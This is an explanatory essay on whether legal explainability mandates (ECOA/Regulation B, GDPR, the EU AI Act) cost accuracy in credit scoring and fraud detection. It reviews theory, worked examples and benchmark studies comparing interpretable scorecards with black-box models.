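# Does mandated explainability reduce predictive performance? Evidence from credit scoring and fraud detection, and what it implies for frontier AI

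## What the rules require, and the three costs they are said to have

Explainability mandates are legal or supervisory duties that require a firm to give reasons for its models' decisions, or to show that it understands those models. In consumer finance, they bear on both lending and fraud detection. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan because its model rates her as too likely to default, and a bank blocks a man's payment for a television because its model rates the payment as probable fraud. In the United States and the European Union, the woman has a legal right to an explanation, while the man is usually entitled to much less.

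Critics argue that explainability mandates make models less accurate, slow down updates and show people how to cheat. How far these claims could be true depends on what a mandate requires, and "explainable" can mean several things that need not go together.

An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can follow. The classic example is the credit scorecard, in which a lender adds up points for things like years in the current job and a clean payment record, then compares the total with a cut-off. Short rule lists are also interpretable, as are additive models, which compute a separate contribution for each input and sum them. A black-box model is too complex to follow in this way. For example, a large tree ensemble may add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can work out why an applicant was refused by reading them.

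A post hoc explanation is an account of a black-box decision that a separate method produces afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for cases close to the one being explained. Both methods leave the black box unchanged and can misdescribe it.

Disclosure means telling people outside the firm how the model works, which is different from making the model understandable. A bank can keep a ten-line scorecard secret, and a company can publish every weight of a neural network that no reader could follow.

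A mandate can therefore require any one of these alone. A supervisor might require that a bank's own staff can understand its model, but let the bank keep it secret from customers. A consumer law might require reasons for each refusal and leave the choice of model to the lender. If a law required only publication, a firm could comply by publishing something unreadable.

### Refused credit in the United States

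The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex and, since it was amended in 1976, has also required them to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or declines to raise a credit limit. It must then notify the applicant in writing. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). If she asks within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to supply them.

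Under Regulation B, a lender must do more than tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. The Official Interpretations that accompany the regulation require reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must name it, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt her, so it need not tell her how many points she lost for the car's age or how new a car would have been new enough.

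The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to black-box models. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it took the position that the duty is the same whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post hoc methods approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The 2023 circular covered the sample form attached to Regulation B, which lists 23 common reasons for refusal and leaves one line open. Lenders could not simply tick the closest reason on the unmodified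 list, according to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents. The withdrawal has limited legal effect, because none of these documents carried the weight of law, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The statute and Regulation B still apply, as do the Official Interpretations that the circulars quoted. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) add that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits, and that courts may still find the old reasoning persuasive. A lender with a black-box model therefore owes the same accurate reasons as before, but it no longer has the regulator's published view on whether a post hoc explanation is good enough.

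These rules do little for a customer whose card is declined at the till. A debit card purchase is not a request for credit, and Regulation B's definition of adverse action excludes most refusals to authorise a single purchase on an existing credit card account.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data in general, including for credit. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when another firm "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).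 The duty to explain can therefore fall on the agency that computes the score as well as on the lender that uses it.

For years lawyers disagreed about how much disclosure "meaningful information" requires. The fullest answer so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the assessment, and the firm claimed trade secrecy. The information it had given CK was of little use to her. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it showed her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

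An Austrian court found the firm in breach, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the decision, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the firm should hand over information including the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, the intervals within which different data earned the same value, and a list of scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

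The Court required a fuller explanation than the firm wanted to give, and a different kind from the one the expert proposed. CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data, however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a blanket rule that put business secrets first.

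The Court requires an explanation, as defined above, but it leaves the type of model open and treats disclosure of the algorithm as neither sufficient nor necessary. It also asks how different data would have changed the result, which the American notice does not. The American notice might list "length of residence" as a reason, whereas the Court asks for something like "Your score would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years."

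### The AI Act's line between credit and fraud

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose. Annex III lists the purposes that make a system "high-risk", including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score (point 5(b)). Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, make them transparent enough for the firms that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people whom a decision significantly affects a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems must also be appropriately accurate, so European legislators evidently did not think that accuracy and explanation were incompatible.

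Point 5(b) excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, limit this exclusion to systems whose main intended use is detecting fraud, such as those that mostly look for anomalies and do not assess anyone's ability or willingness to repay. Systems that check for money laundering do not fall under the exclusion, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that most are not high-risk anyway, because they seldom assess creditworthiness. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

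The category excludes systems that only set prices, even if they use a credit score as an input, but includes those that score and price in a single process. It also excludes systems used for premium credit cards and holiday loans, because the Commission does not count these as essential services. The car loan applicant is probably still covered.

None of this applies yet. The Act's duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply to a privately run system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Until the duties start, a European who wants an explanation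 of a credit score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The man with the blocked payment again has less protection. The AI Act does not class his bank's fraud model as high-risk. The GDPR could still help him, but only if the block affects him "significantly", and losing one purchase may not.

None of these duties requires or forbids a particular type of model. The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest, but its test was whether the lender could give accurate reasons. US bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing model risk, which affects how fast a bank can change a model more than which model it chooses. If mandates push lenders towards interpretable models, they do so indirectly. For example, a cautious legal department may prefer a scorecard because it can then prove that the notice gives the true reasons.

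### How to measure what a model loses

Any claim about lost accuracy needs a measure, and the usual ones can disagree. The standard measure in credit is the AUC (area under the curve): the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is the same information on another scale:

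Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

On the Gini scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking still scores 1. A gap of 0.01 in AUC is a gap of 0.02 in Gini, so the same difference between two models looks twice as large in a study that reports Gini as in one that reports AUC.

Fraud teams care more about recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of frauds a model catches when the team accepts wrongly flagging a chosen share of honest payments. Suppose 14 payments arrive, of which 4 are frauds (F) and 10 are honest (H), and the bank will tolerate flagging one honest payment in ten. Two models rank the payments from riskiest to safest.

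| Model | Ranking, riskiest first | Fraud–honest pairs in the right order | AUC | Gini | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F F F H H H H H H H H F H H | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| B | H H F F F F H H H H H H H H | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 of 4 (0%) |

There are 40 ways to pair a fraud with an honest payment, and each model ranks the fraud higher in 32 of them, so their AUCs are identical. Model A is still the better fraud detector. Each model is allowed one mistake, and model A catches three frauds before making it, whereas model B makes it on its first flag. The AUC weights every part of the ranking equally, but a fraud team acts only on the top.

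The share of honest payments that a bank can wrongly flag has to be small because honest payments vastly outnumber frauds. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank that wrongly flags 1% of honest payments blocks about ten of them for every attempted fraud. Lenders set their cut-offs much further down the ranking, and many also use the score to set interest rates, so a measure of the whole ranking, such as AUC, makes more sense for them. A small loss of AUC may therefore reflect the damage fairly in credit scoring but poorly in fraud detection.

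### Accuracy, agility and gaming

The accuracy cost is the predictive performance a firm loses by using a model that satisfies the mandate instead of the best one available. It arises most directly when a mandate, or a firm's caution about one, rules out black-box models. A lender that keeps its black box and adds post hoc explanations loses no accuracy, but it risks giving wrong explanations, which is itself a breach of Regulation B.

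Agility is how quickly a firm can change a deployed model when the data or the adversary changes. Mandates could slow these changes, since each new version may need new documentation, validation and a check that the stated reasons still match the model. Timing rules can also discourage them. The AI Act will not apply to existing systems until their design changes significantly, so a European lender will have a legal reason to leave an old credit model alone after December 2027.

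Gaming means changing one's observed data to get a better decision without becoming less risky. This cost depends on what information reaches the people the model scores, and hardly at all on whether the bank's analysts can follow the model. An American notice names a few factors, and a European explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested may reveal roughly where a threshold lies. Whether people actually use such knowledge to cheat is a separate dispute.

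Fraud detection is more adversarial than credit scoring. Most loan applicants are honest, and whether they repay depends far more on their income, their health and the state of the economy than on what they know about the model. When a refused applicant pays down her card balances because a notice mentioned them, she becomes a better risk rather than gaming the model. Congress intended the notices to help people improve their credit in this way.

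Fraudsters, unlike borrowers, cannot become better risks. They intend to steal regardless of the model's score, and they choose every input they control, such as the amount, shop or time of day, to get the payment approved. They learn within seconds whether it was, and can try again with another stolen card number. When a tactic stops working, they drop it, and the relation between the data and the outcome changes. This is called concept drift. In credit, it comes mostly from recessions and shifts in who applies, not from people trying to defeat the lender.

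Credit scoring and fraud detection overlap when, for example, a loan applicant submits a forged payslip. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that detects the forgery counts as fraud detection and is not classed as high-risk, even if the lender then uses its output to judge the applicant's creditworthiness.

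## Theory: when a limit on complexity must cost accuracy

In principle, a lender that rules out some kinds of model can never predict better than one that considers every kind. In practice it sometimes does, because lenders have to learn their models from limited data. The theoretical dispute over whether restricting models reduces accuracy is mostly about how often limited data cancels the advantage of having more kinds to choose from.

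Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out the argument without defining interpretability. They suppose only that somebody can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, and they treat a mandate as an instruction to choose among the interpretable ones. Call the full set of models H and the interpretable subset H_I, and let R(h) be the chance that model h misclassifies a new case. Then:

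lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in H_I

The proof takes one step. The best interpretable model also belongs to H, so the best model in H is at least as good.

However, a lender never gets to pick the best model in a set. It picks the one that best fits its past borrowers, and some of what it fits is chance. The fitted model's error therefore has two parts:

error of the fitted model = approximation error + estimation error

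The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, and the estimation error is how much worse the fitted model does than that best model. Shrinking the set can never reduce the approximation error, but it usually reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by chance. The total error can therefore rise or fall. As Dziugaite and colleagues point out, this is why some researchers find that interpretability reduces accuracy and others find that it improves it, without contradicting each other.

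### A worked example

Suppose a lender asks each applicant whether they moved house in the past year and whether they changed jobs. People who did both have usually moved for work, and people who did neither are settled, so only 10% of each group default. Of those who did just one, 30% default. All four combinations of answers are equally common.

| Moved house | Changed jobs | Applicants | Default | Repay |
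|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 30 | 70 |

An ordinary scorecard adds points for each answer separately. In this example, 40 of the 200 people who moved default, as do 40 of the 200 who didn't. The counts are the same for people who changed jobs and people who didn't. Neither answer predicts default by itself, so the best scorecard gives everyone a risk of 20%. Every defaulter then ties with every repayer, and since a tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.5. No other allocation of points gives a higher AUC. Changing every yes to a no and every no to a yes reverses the ranking that any additive score produces but leaves everyone's risk the same, so the AUC must equal one minus itself, which makes it 0.5.

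The true rule scores people who did exactly one of the two things at 30% and everyone else at 10%. There are 80 defaulters and 320 repayers, which makes 25,600 defaulter-repayer pairs. The true rule ranks the defaulter as riskier in 60 × 180 = 10,800 pairs and ties in 12,000. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (10,800 + 6,000) / 25,600, or about 0.656.

A lender can close this gap without a black box by adding one line to the scorecard: "add points if exactly one answer is yes". Statisticians call this an interaction term because its contribution depends on two inputs together. The scorecard is still easy to read, and its AUC is now also 0.656.

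The same example shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the lender has to estimate the risks from n past borrowers in each combination. It could use one default rate for everyone, two rates (one for people whose answers agree and one for those whose answers differ), or four (one per combination). The observed default rate in a combination with true risk p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so we can calculate the average squared gap between estimated and true risk.

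| Past borrowers per combination | One rate | Two rates | Four rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.01 + 0.0375/n | 0.075/n | 0.15/n |
| 5 | 0.0175 | 0.0150 | 0.0300 |
| 12 | 0.0131 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.0104 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |

With five borrowers per combination, the flexible four-rate model does worse than a single rate that ignores both questions, and it needs 12 per combination to do better. The two-rate model beats the four-rate model at every sample size because its one restriction happens to be true, but the lender has to know which restriction to impose.

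This is harder with real data. A lender with two questions has one pair to consider, while a lender with 518 variables has 133,903. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, found that adding terms for pairs of variables made linear models more accurate but much longer, and so harder to read. It also found that an algorithm that searches for the sparsest accurate decision tree could take up to a hundred times as long as the traditional method. So an accurate interpretable model may exist but be slow to find.

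### Rudin's case that the trade-off is often a myth

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the belief that interpretability *necessarily* reduces accuracy, which she called a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a credit file, neural networks and large tree ensembles often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists once analysts have prepared the data well. She conceded that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision.

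Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1880s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these significantly improved the predictions, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse.

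This is good evidence that interpretability helps people develop models, but weaker evidence that the deployed model should be interpretable. A lender could find the errors with a scorecard and then train a black box on the corrected data, where the restricted-class argument would still apply.

Rudin also argues that many comparisons are unfair to simple models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says the simple models Breiman had in mind were linear models and CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees. CART chooses one split at a time, taking whichever looks best at each step. In the example above, neither question looks useful alone, so such a method may never make the first split, although a tree that uses both questions reproduces the true rule exactly.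 Newer algorithms that search for the best small tree as a whole would find it. Rudin also recommends sparse additive models, but these would fail here without the interaction term.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious. It reports one side's view that the trade-off is real in theory but rarely seen in practice, partly because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability.

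### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the small accuracy gaps. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect: on many datasets, many very different models predict about equally well. The Rashomon set is the group of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one, and the Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that falls in this set.

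When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from one sample to the next, so models that fit the training data well tend to do worse on new data. The analyst notices this in testing and restricts the class of models, for example to shallower trees. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a class that perform close to the best one, is higher in this smaller class. For ridge regression, a type of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, there is a direct proof that adding noise to the inputs raises the ratio.

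A large set of models that fit the data well is likely to include a simple one. Suppose a complicated curve fits the data well, and so does every curve within a certain distance of it. Any simpler curve within that distance then fits well too.

The argument requires that outcomes be noisy and that the simple class contain something close to the good complex models. The two-question example is very noisy, since even the true rule has an AUC of only 0.656. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the measure. The mean squared error of the predictions is 0.16 for the plain scorecard and 0.15 for the true rule, so an analyst who tolerates 7% more error would count both as good models. But the scorecard's AUC is no better than guessing. The theory shows that near-ties are common, but a lender must still decide how large a difference in performance to accept.

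A recent medical study fits this explanation. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested models for allocating kidneys from deceased donors and found that its interpretable system was 0.014 less accurate than a large tree ensemble. One group of kidneys was hard for every model. The paper suggests, but did not test, that outcomes in this group may be so inherently uncertain that extra complexity can do little to improve accuracy.

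### Where the data are rich

Rudin accepts that the argument does not cover every domain. She separates noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems where the inputs settle the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Vision and language problems are of the second kind, and neural networks dominate both. When labels come without noise from a complicated function, more data keeps shrinking the estimation error, but no amount of data lets a simple class of models fit a function it cannot represent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly argues that language needs very flexible models because its structure is complex and unknown.

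Credit scoring is noisy in Rudin's sense. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on whether she later loses her job or falls ill, which her application can't reveal. How noisy fraud detection is depends on what the bank can see. A payment is already either genuine or fraudulent when it arrives, so the only uncertainty comes from missing information. If the bank sees only the amount, the shop and the time, honest and fraudulent payments often look alike and the problem is noisy. If it also sees the device, the customer's typing rhythm and years of purchases, much of the uncertainty disappears, and the remaining pattern may be too intricate for a short rule.

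The theory therefore predicts a small loss of accuracy for ordinary credit files, and a larger one for fraud teams with rich data and for lenders that learn from raw bank transactions instead of prepared summaries. Only tests on the same data can show how large these losses are.

### A regulator who sees part of the model

Another reason for regulators to restrict models is that their goals often differ from lenders'. A regulator may want smaller racial gaps in lending, or scores that hold up in a recession. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator that cannot understand all of a lender's algorithm. The regulator can either ban complex models, which gives it full control over the algorithm, or allow them and check a simplified explanation.

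The explanation is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The regulator announces what the explanation must look like, and the lender then chooses any model that passes. The lender wants the lowest mean squared error, so it complies on the part that the explanation covers and otherwise does as it likes. Write f for the model the lender prefers and f* for the one the regulator prefers. When the two disagree about applicants' scores, the regulator does better without the ban if and only if:

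the part of (f − f*) that the explanation misses < the part of f* that a simple model misses

Both sides are average squared errors. The ban is a mistake when a simple description fits the disagreement better than it fits the regulator's own ideal model.

Suppose that, in the two-question example, a recession raises the default rate from 30% to 40% for people who did just one of the two things and leaves it at 10% for everyone else. The regulator wants scores to match default rates in a recession, but the lender wants them to match the rates in normal times.

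| Policy | Score if the answers agree | Score if they differ | Regulator's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 10% | 30% | 0.0050 |
| Ban on interaction terms | 25% | 25% | 0.0225 |
| Check of the average score and each answer's separate effect | 15% | 35% | 0.0025 |
| Check that also covers the interaction | 10% | 40% | 0 |

The ban is worse for the regulator than no oversight. The third policy raises the average score to the regulator's preferred 25%, but the lender keeps its own 20-point gap between the groups because the explanation doesn't cover that gap.

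A ban makes more sense if the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or if simple models are nearly as good. In their latest abstract, from 2024, Blattner and colleagues write that a ban is inefficient as long as the misalignment between the two sides is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better. If the two sides agree on each applicant's risk and merely care about different groups of applicants, a ban can only do harm.

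The last row of the table also shows why it matters what an explanation covers. General-purpose tools are designed to summarise as much of a model's average behaviour as possible. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should instead choose the variables that best describe its disagreement with the lender. For example, the two might disagree about a home-equity credit line, which could be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. A general-purpose explanation might report the effect of past defaults, because these account for more of the variation in scores, even if the lender and the regulator already agree about them. An explanation aimed at the disagreement would report the effect of the credit line.

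### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the models predicted default within two years. The complex model was a set of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The simple model and the explanations used five variables each. In one test, the regulator wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants, and the lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

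| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model only | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, general-purpose explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Both explanation rules beat the simple model on fairness and accuracy, but the simple model used only five variables, which makes it a weak comparison. Its error was 0.0169 higher than that of the boosted trees. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, only 0.0025 higher than the trees, so the other 0.0144 comes from discarding 513 variables. On AUC, the boosted trees scored 0.867, a logistic regression with every variable scored 0.863, and one of the neural networks scored only 0.850. These results are a strong argument against a five-variable limit but a much weaker one against additive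 scorecards in general.

In the other test, the regulator cared only about a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all repay in normal times and all default in a recession. The regulator's error was 0.196 with the lender's simple model, 0.178 with an unrestricted complex one, and about 0.156 with either kind of explanation, so targeting hardly mattered. They describe the gains as good for both sides, but whether the lender gains depends on which simple model is used for comparison. If we apply the weights they give the lender (80% on normal times and 20% on the recession), its error under the targeted rule is 0.131, which is lower than with the simple model the regulator would choose (0.142) but higher than with the simple model the lender would choose for itself (0.123).

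The targeted approach also requires the regulator to know where the disagreement lies. That is realistic for a known concern such as race, but a lender could still misbehave in ways nobody thought to check. The reasons in an American refusal notice are closer to a general-purpose explanation, since they are whichever factors most affected the score.

Regulators could also ignore the model and punish bad results. In an early draft, Blattner and colleagues argued that this makes honest lenders too cautious, because they could be punished for bad luck. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, favour checking the trained model before the lender uses it, arguing that rules set before training are too rigid and rules based on outcomes are too blunt. But checking a complex model can be expensive, which may rule it out for a regulator with few staff.

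### Explanation rules and competition

An explanation rule could also hurt customers without making any model less accurate. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, deliberately assume that explanations cost nothing, lose no accuracy and give no help to cheats. They cite Rudin as their reason for leaving out the accuracy cost. Two firms sell a product such as a loan, and each chooses how much to explain, then its quality, then its price. A customer's benefit from buying, apart from a constant, is:

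θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer values quality, and p is the price. The distance d measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, t is how much customers mind the mismatch, and ξ is how much the firm explains, from 0 to 1.

When both firms explain everything, ξ is 1 and the last term disappears. Customers gain, but the firms differ in one fewer way, so they compete harder on price and their profits fall. If quality is expensive to produce and customers care a lot about explanations, both firms can end up losing money and leaving the market, and then customers can't buy at all. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, a mandatory level of explanation does at least as well for society as an optional one, and often better, if the regulator chooses it well. But the best level may be less than full explanation.

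In the version that Mohammadi and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, the regulator considers only consumers' gains and the model includes accuracy. In this model, flexible rules beat both full transparency and no regulation. *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis's summary for their university, gives the example of insurance, where customers may prefer partial explanations if this leads firms to offer better products.

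Mohammadi and colleagues present a theoretical model without market data, and their worst outcome depends on the market having only two sellers. The American and European rules on credit decisions also require much less than a full explanation.

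## Credit scoring: interpretable and black-box models on the same data

The theory predicts that interpretable models will be slightly less accurate on ordinary credit files. Researchers measure the difference by training an interpretable model and a black box on the same past borrowers, then comparing how well each ranks borrowers outside the training data. The black box's AUC is higher by anywhere from 0 to about 0.06, depending heavily on which interpretable model the researchers chose.

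### Public benchmarks

In 2003, Baesens and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight credit datasets. According to *Predicting credit default probabilities using machine learning techniques* (2019), linear methods did only slightly worse than non-linear ones, which suggests that credit data contain little non-linearity.

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) updated that work with 41 methods, eight real datasets and six measures of accuracy. Single neural networks beat logistic regression only slightly. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, did better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports that the ensembles' gain is consistently 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC and that credit-scoring researchers have relied on this result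 for a decade.

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, later released data for a competition in explainable machine learning. The data cover 10,459 people who opened a home-equity line of credit, a revolving loan secured on a house, between 2000 and 2002. Models use 23 variables to predict who fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. About 52% did, because the sample contains a far higher share of such borrowers than a real portfolio.

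Davis, Lo and colleagues, in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, compared models on this file by five-fold cross-validation. They split the borrowers into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 70.7% | 0.706 |
| Shallow decision tree | 72.3% | 0.742 |
| Random forest of 140 trees | 73.8% | 0.798 |
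| Two-layer additive model | 74.1% | 0.810 |
| Neural network | 74.8% | 0.814 |

Davis and colleagues conclude that the neural network outperforms every other model. However, its AUC is only 0.004 higher than that of an interpretable additive model built by a team that included Rudin, which is less than the standard error of each estimate (about 0.008). In the additive model, experts sort the variables into families, the model gives each family a sub-score, and a second step combines the sub-scores. The difference in accuracy between the two models is about 12 people in a test group of 1,973.

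The one-rule model looks much worse, but it is a poor stand-in for interpretable models in general. It classes a borrower as a bad risk if her "external risk estimate" is below 72. That estimate is itself a condensed credit score, so the rule is short only because another model has already done most of the work. The rule's low AUC is also partly a matter of arithmetic. A yes-or-no rule puts everyone on each side of the line in a tie, which gives:

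AUC = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

With the rule's error rates of 31.1% and 27.6%, this comes to 0.706. A scorecard that gives people many possible totals doesn't have this limitation.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built such a scorecard by hand from the same data. They cut each variable into a few bands and gave each band points. For example, a borrower loses 11 points if her external risk estimate is 67 or lower and gains 14 if it is above 81. Working by hand let them see that default rates did not fall steadily with the time since a borrower's last missed payment, so they merged two bands to satisfy the competition's rule that this relation should be steady.

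They then trained boosted trees, random forests and other challengers on three-quarters of the borrowers, including automated systems that ran for up to eight hours. On the remaining quarter, the complex models beat the 16-variable scorecard only slightly. The best result came from a logistic regression that used smooth curves instead of straight lines for 13 of the variables. Bücker and colleagues attribute these results to the simple structure of the data and their own careful preparation of it. They expect machine learning to gain an edge as lenders turn to transaction records, which have too many variables for analysts to prepare by hand.

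### Interpretable models that learn their own curves

Newer interpretable models automate much of this preparation. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns a separate curve for each input. It fits very small trees to one input at a time, cycling through all the inputs up to thousands of times, and each tree corrects a little of the remaining error. The finished model is a set of graphs, and an analyst scores an applicant by reading one value off each graph and adding them up. The analyst can also let the EBM learn terms for pairs of inputs.

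Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from logistic regression instead. It grows trees with one or two splits, turns their branches into yes-or-no variables, and adds these to the regression, with a penalty that limits the use of variables that contribute little. In the two-question example, a two-split tree could supply the variable "did not move house but changed jobs", which is enough for a logistic regression to reproduce the true rule.

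Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested both on loans from Lending Club, a former American peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans issued from then until December 2018. This is more realistic than a random split, since a lender always applies its model to later applicants. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. With all 87 variables, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees) had 0.669, and the EBM had 0.674. PLTR did worse than XGBoost and the EBM.

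Schwartz and colleagues did not tune these models extensively, so the EBM's small win over XGBoost is best read as a tie. They also found most of the variables unnecessary. When they retrained the EBM on the variables most important to XGBoost, using more than ten brought no substantial gain. Pairwise terms added little, improving one accuracy measure by at most 0.4%. One such term implied that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large loans, which makes no financial sense. A bank could therefore leave out the pairwise terms, at least on these data.

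### Hybrids that keep a scorecard inside

Another approach keeps the scorecard and corrects it. Kanziga and colleagues fit a logistic regression and then train boosted trees on its errors:

final risk = scorecard's risk + weight × correction

The hybrid model gives XGBoost more weight where the scorecard is less certain. The test used data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. On held-out customers, the AUC was 0.719 for the scorecard alone, 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.776 for the hybrid.

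The hybrid matches the black box, but it is only partly readable. For each borrower, Kanziga and colleagues calculate how much of the prediction comes from the scorecard:

interpretability ratio = scorecard's risk / (scorecard's risk + size of the weighted correction)

They call a prediction fully interpretable if the ratio is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. About 65% of the predictions for the Taiwanese borrowers were ML-driven, and only 6% were fully interpretable.

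For a given correction, the ratio also rises with the borrower's risk. If the scorecard risk is 60% and the correction is five percentage points, the ratio is 0.92. If the scorecard risk is 10%, the same correction gives 0.67. This partly explains why 69.5% of the fully interpretable group defaulted, compared with 12.5% of the ML-driven group. This pattern may help with refusal notices, because the people a lender refuses are mostly those whose predictions depend more on the scorecard.

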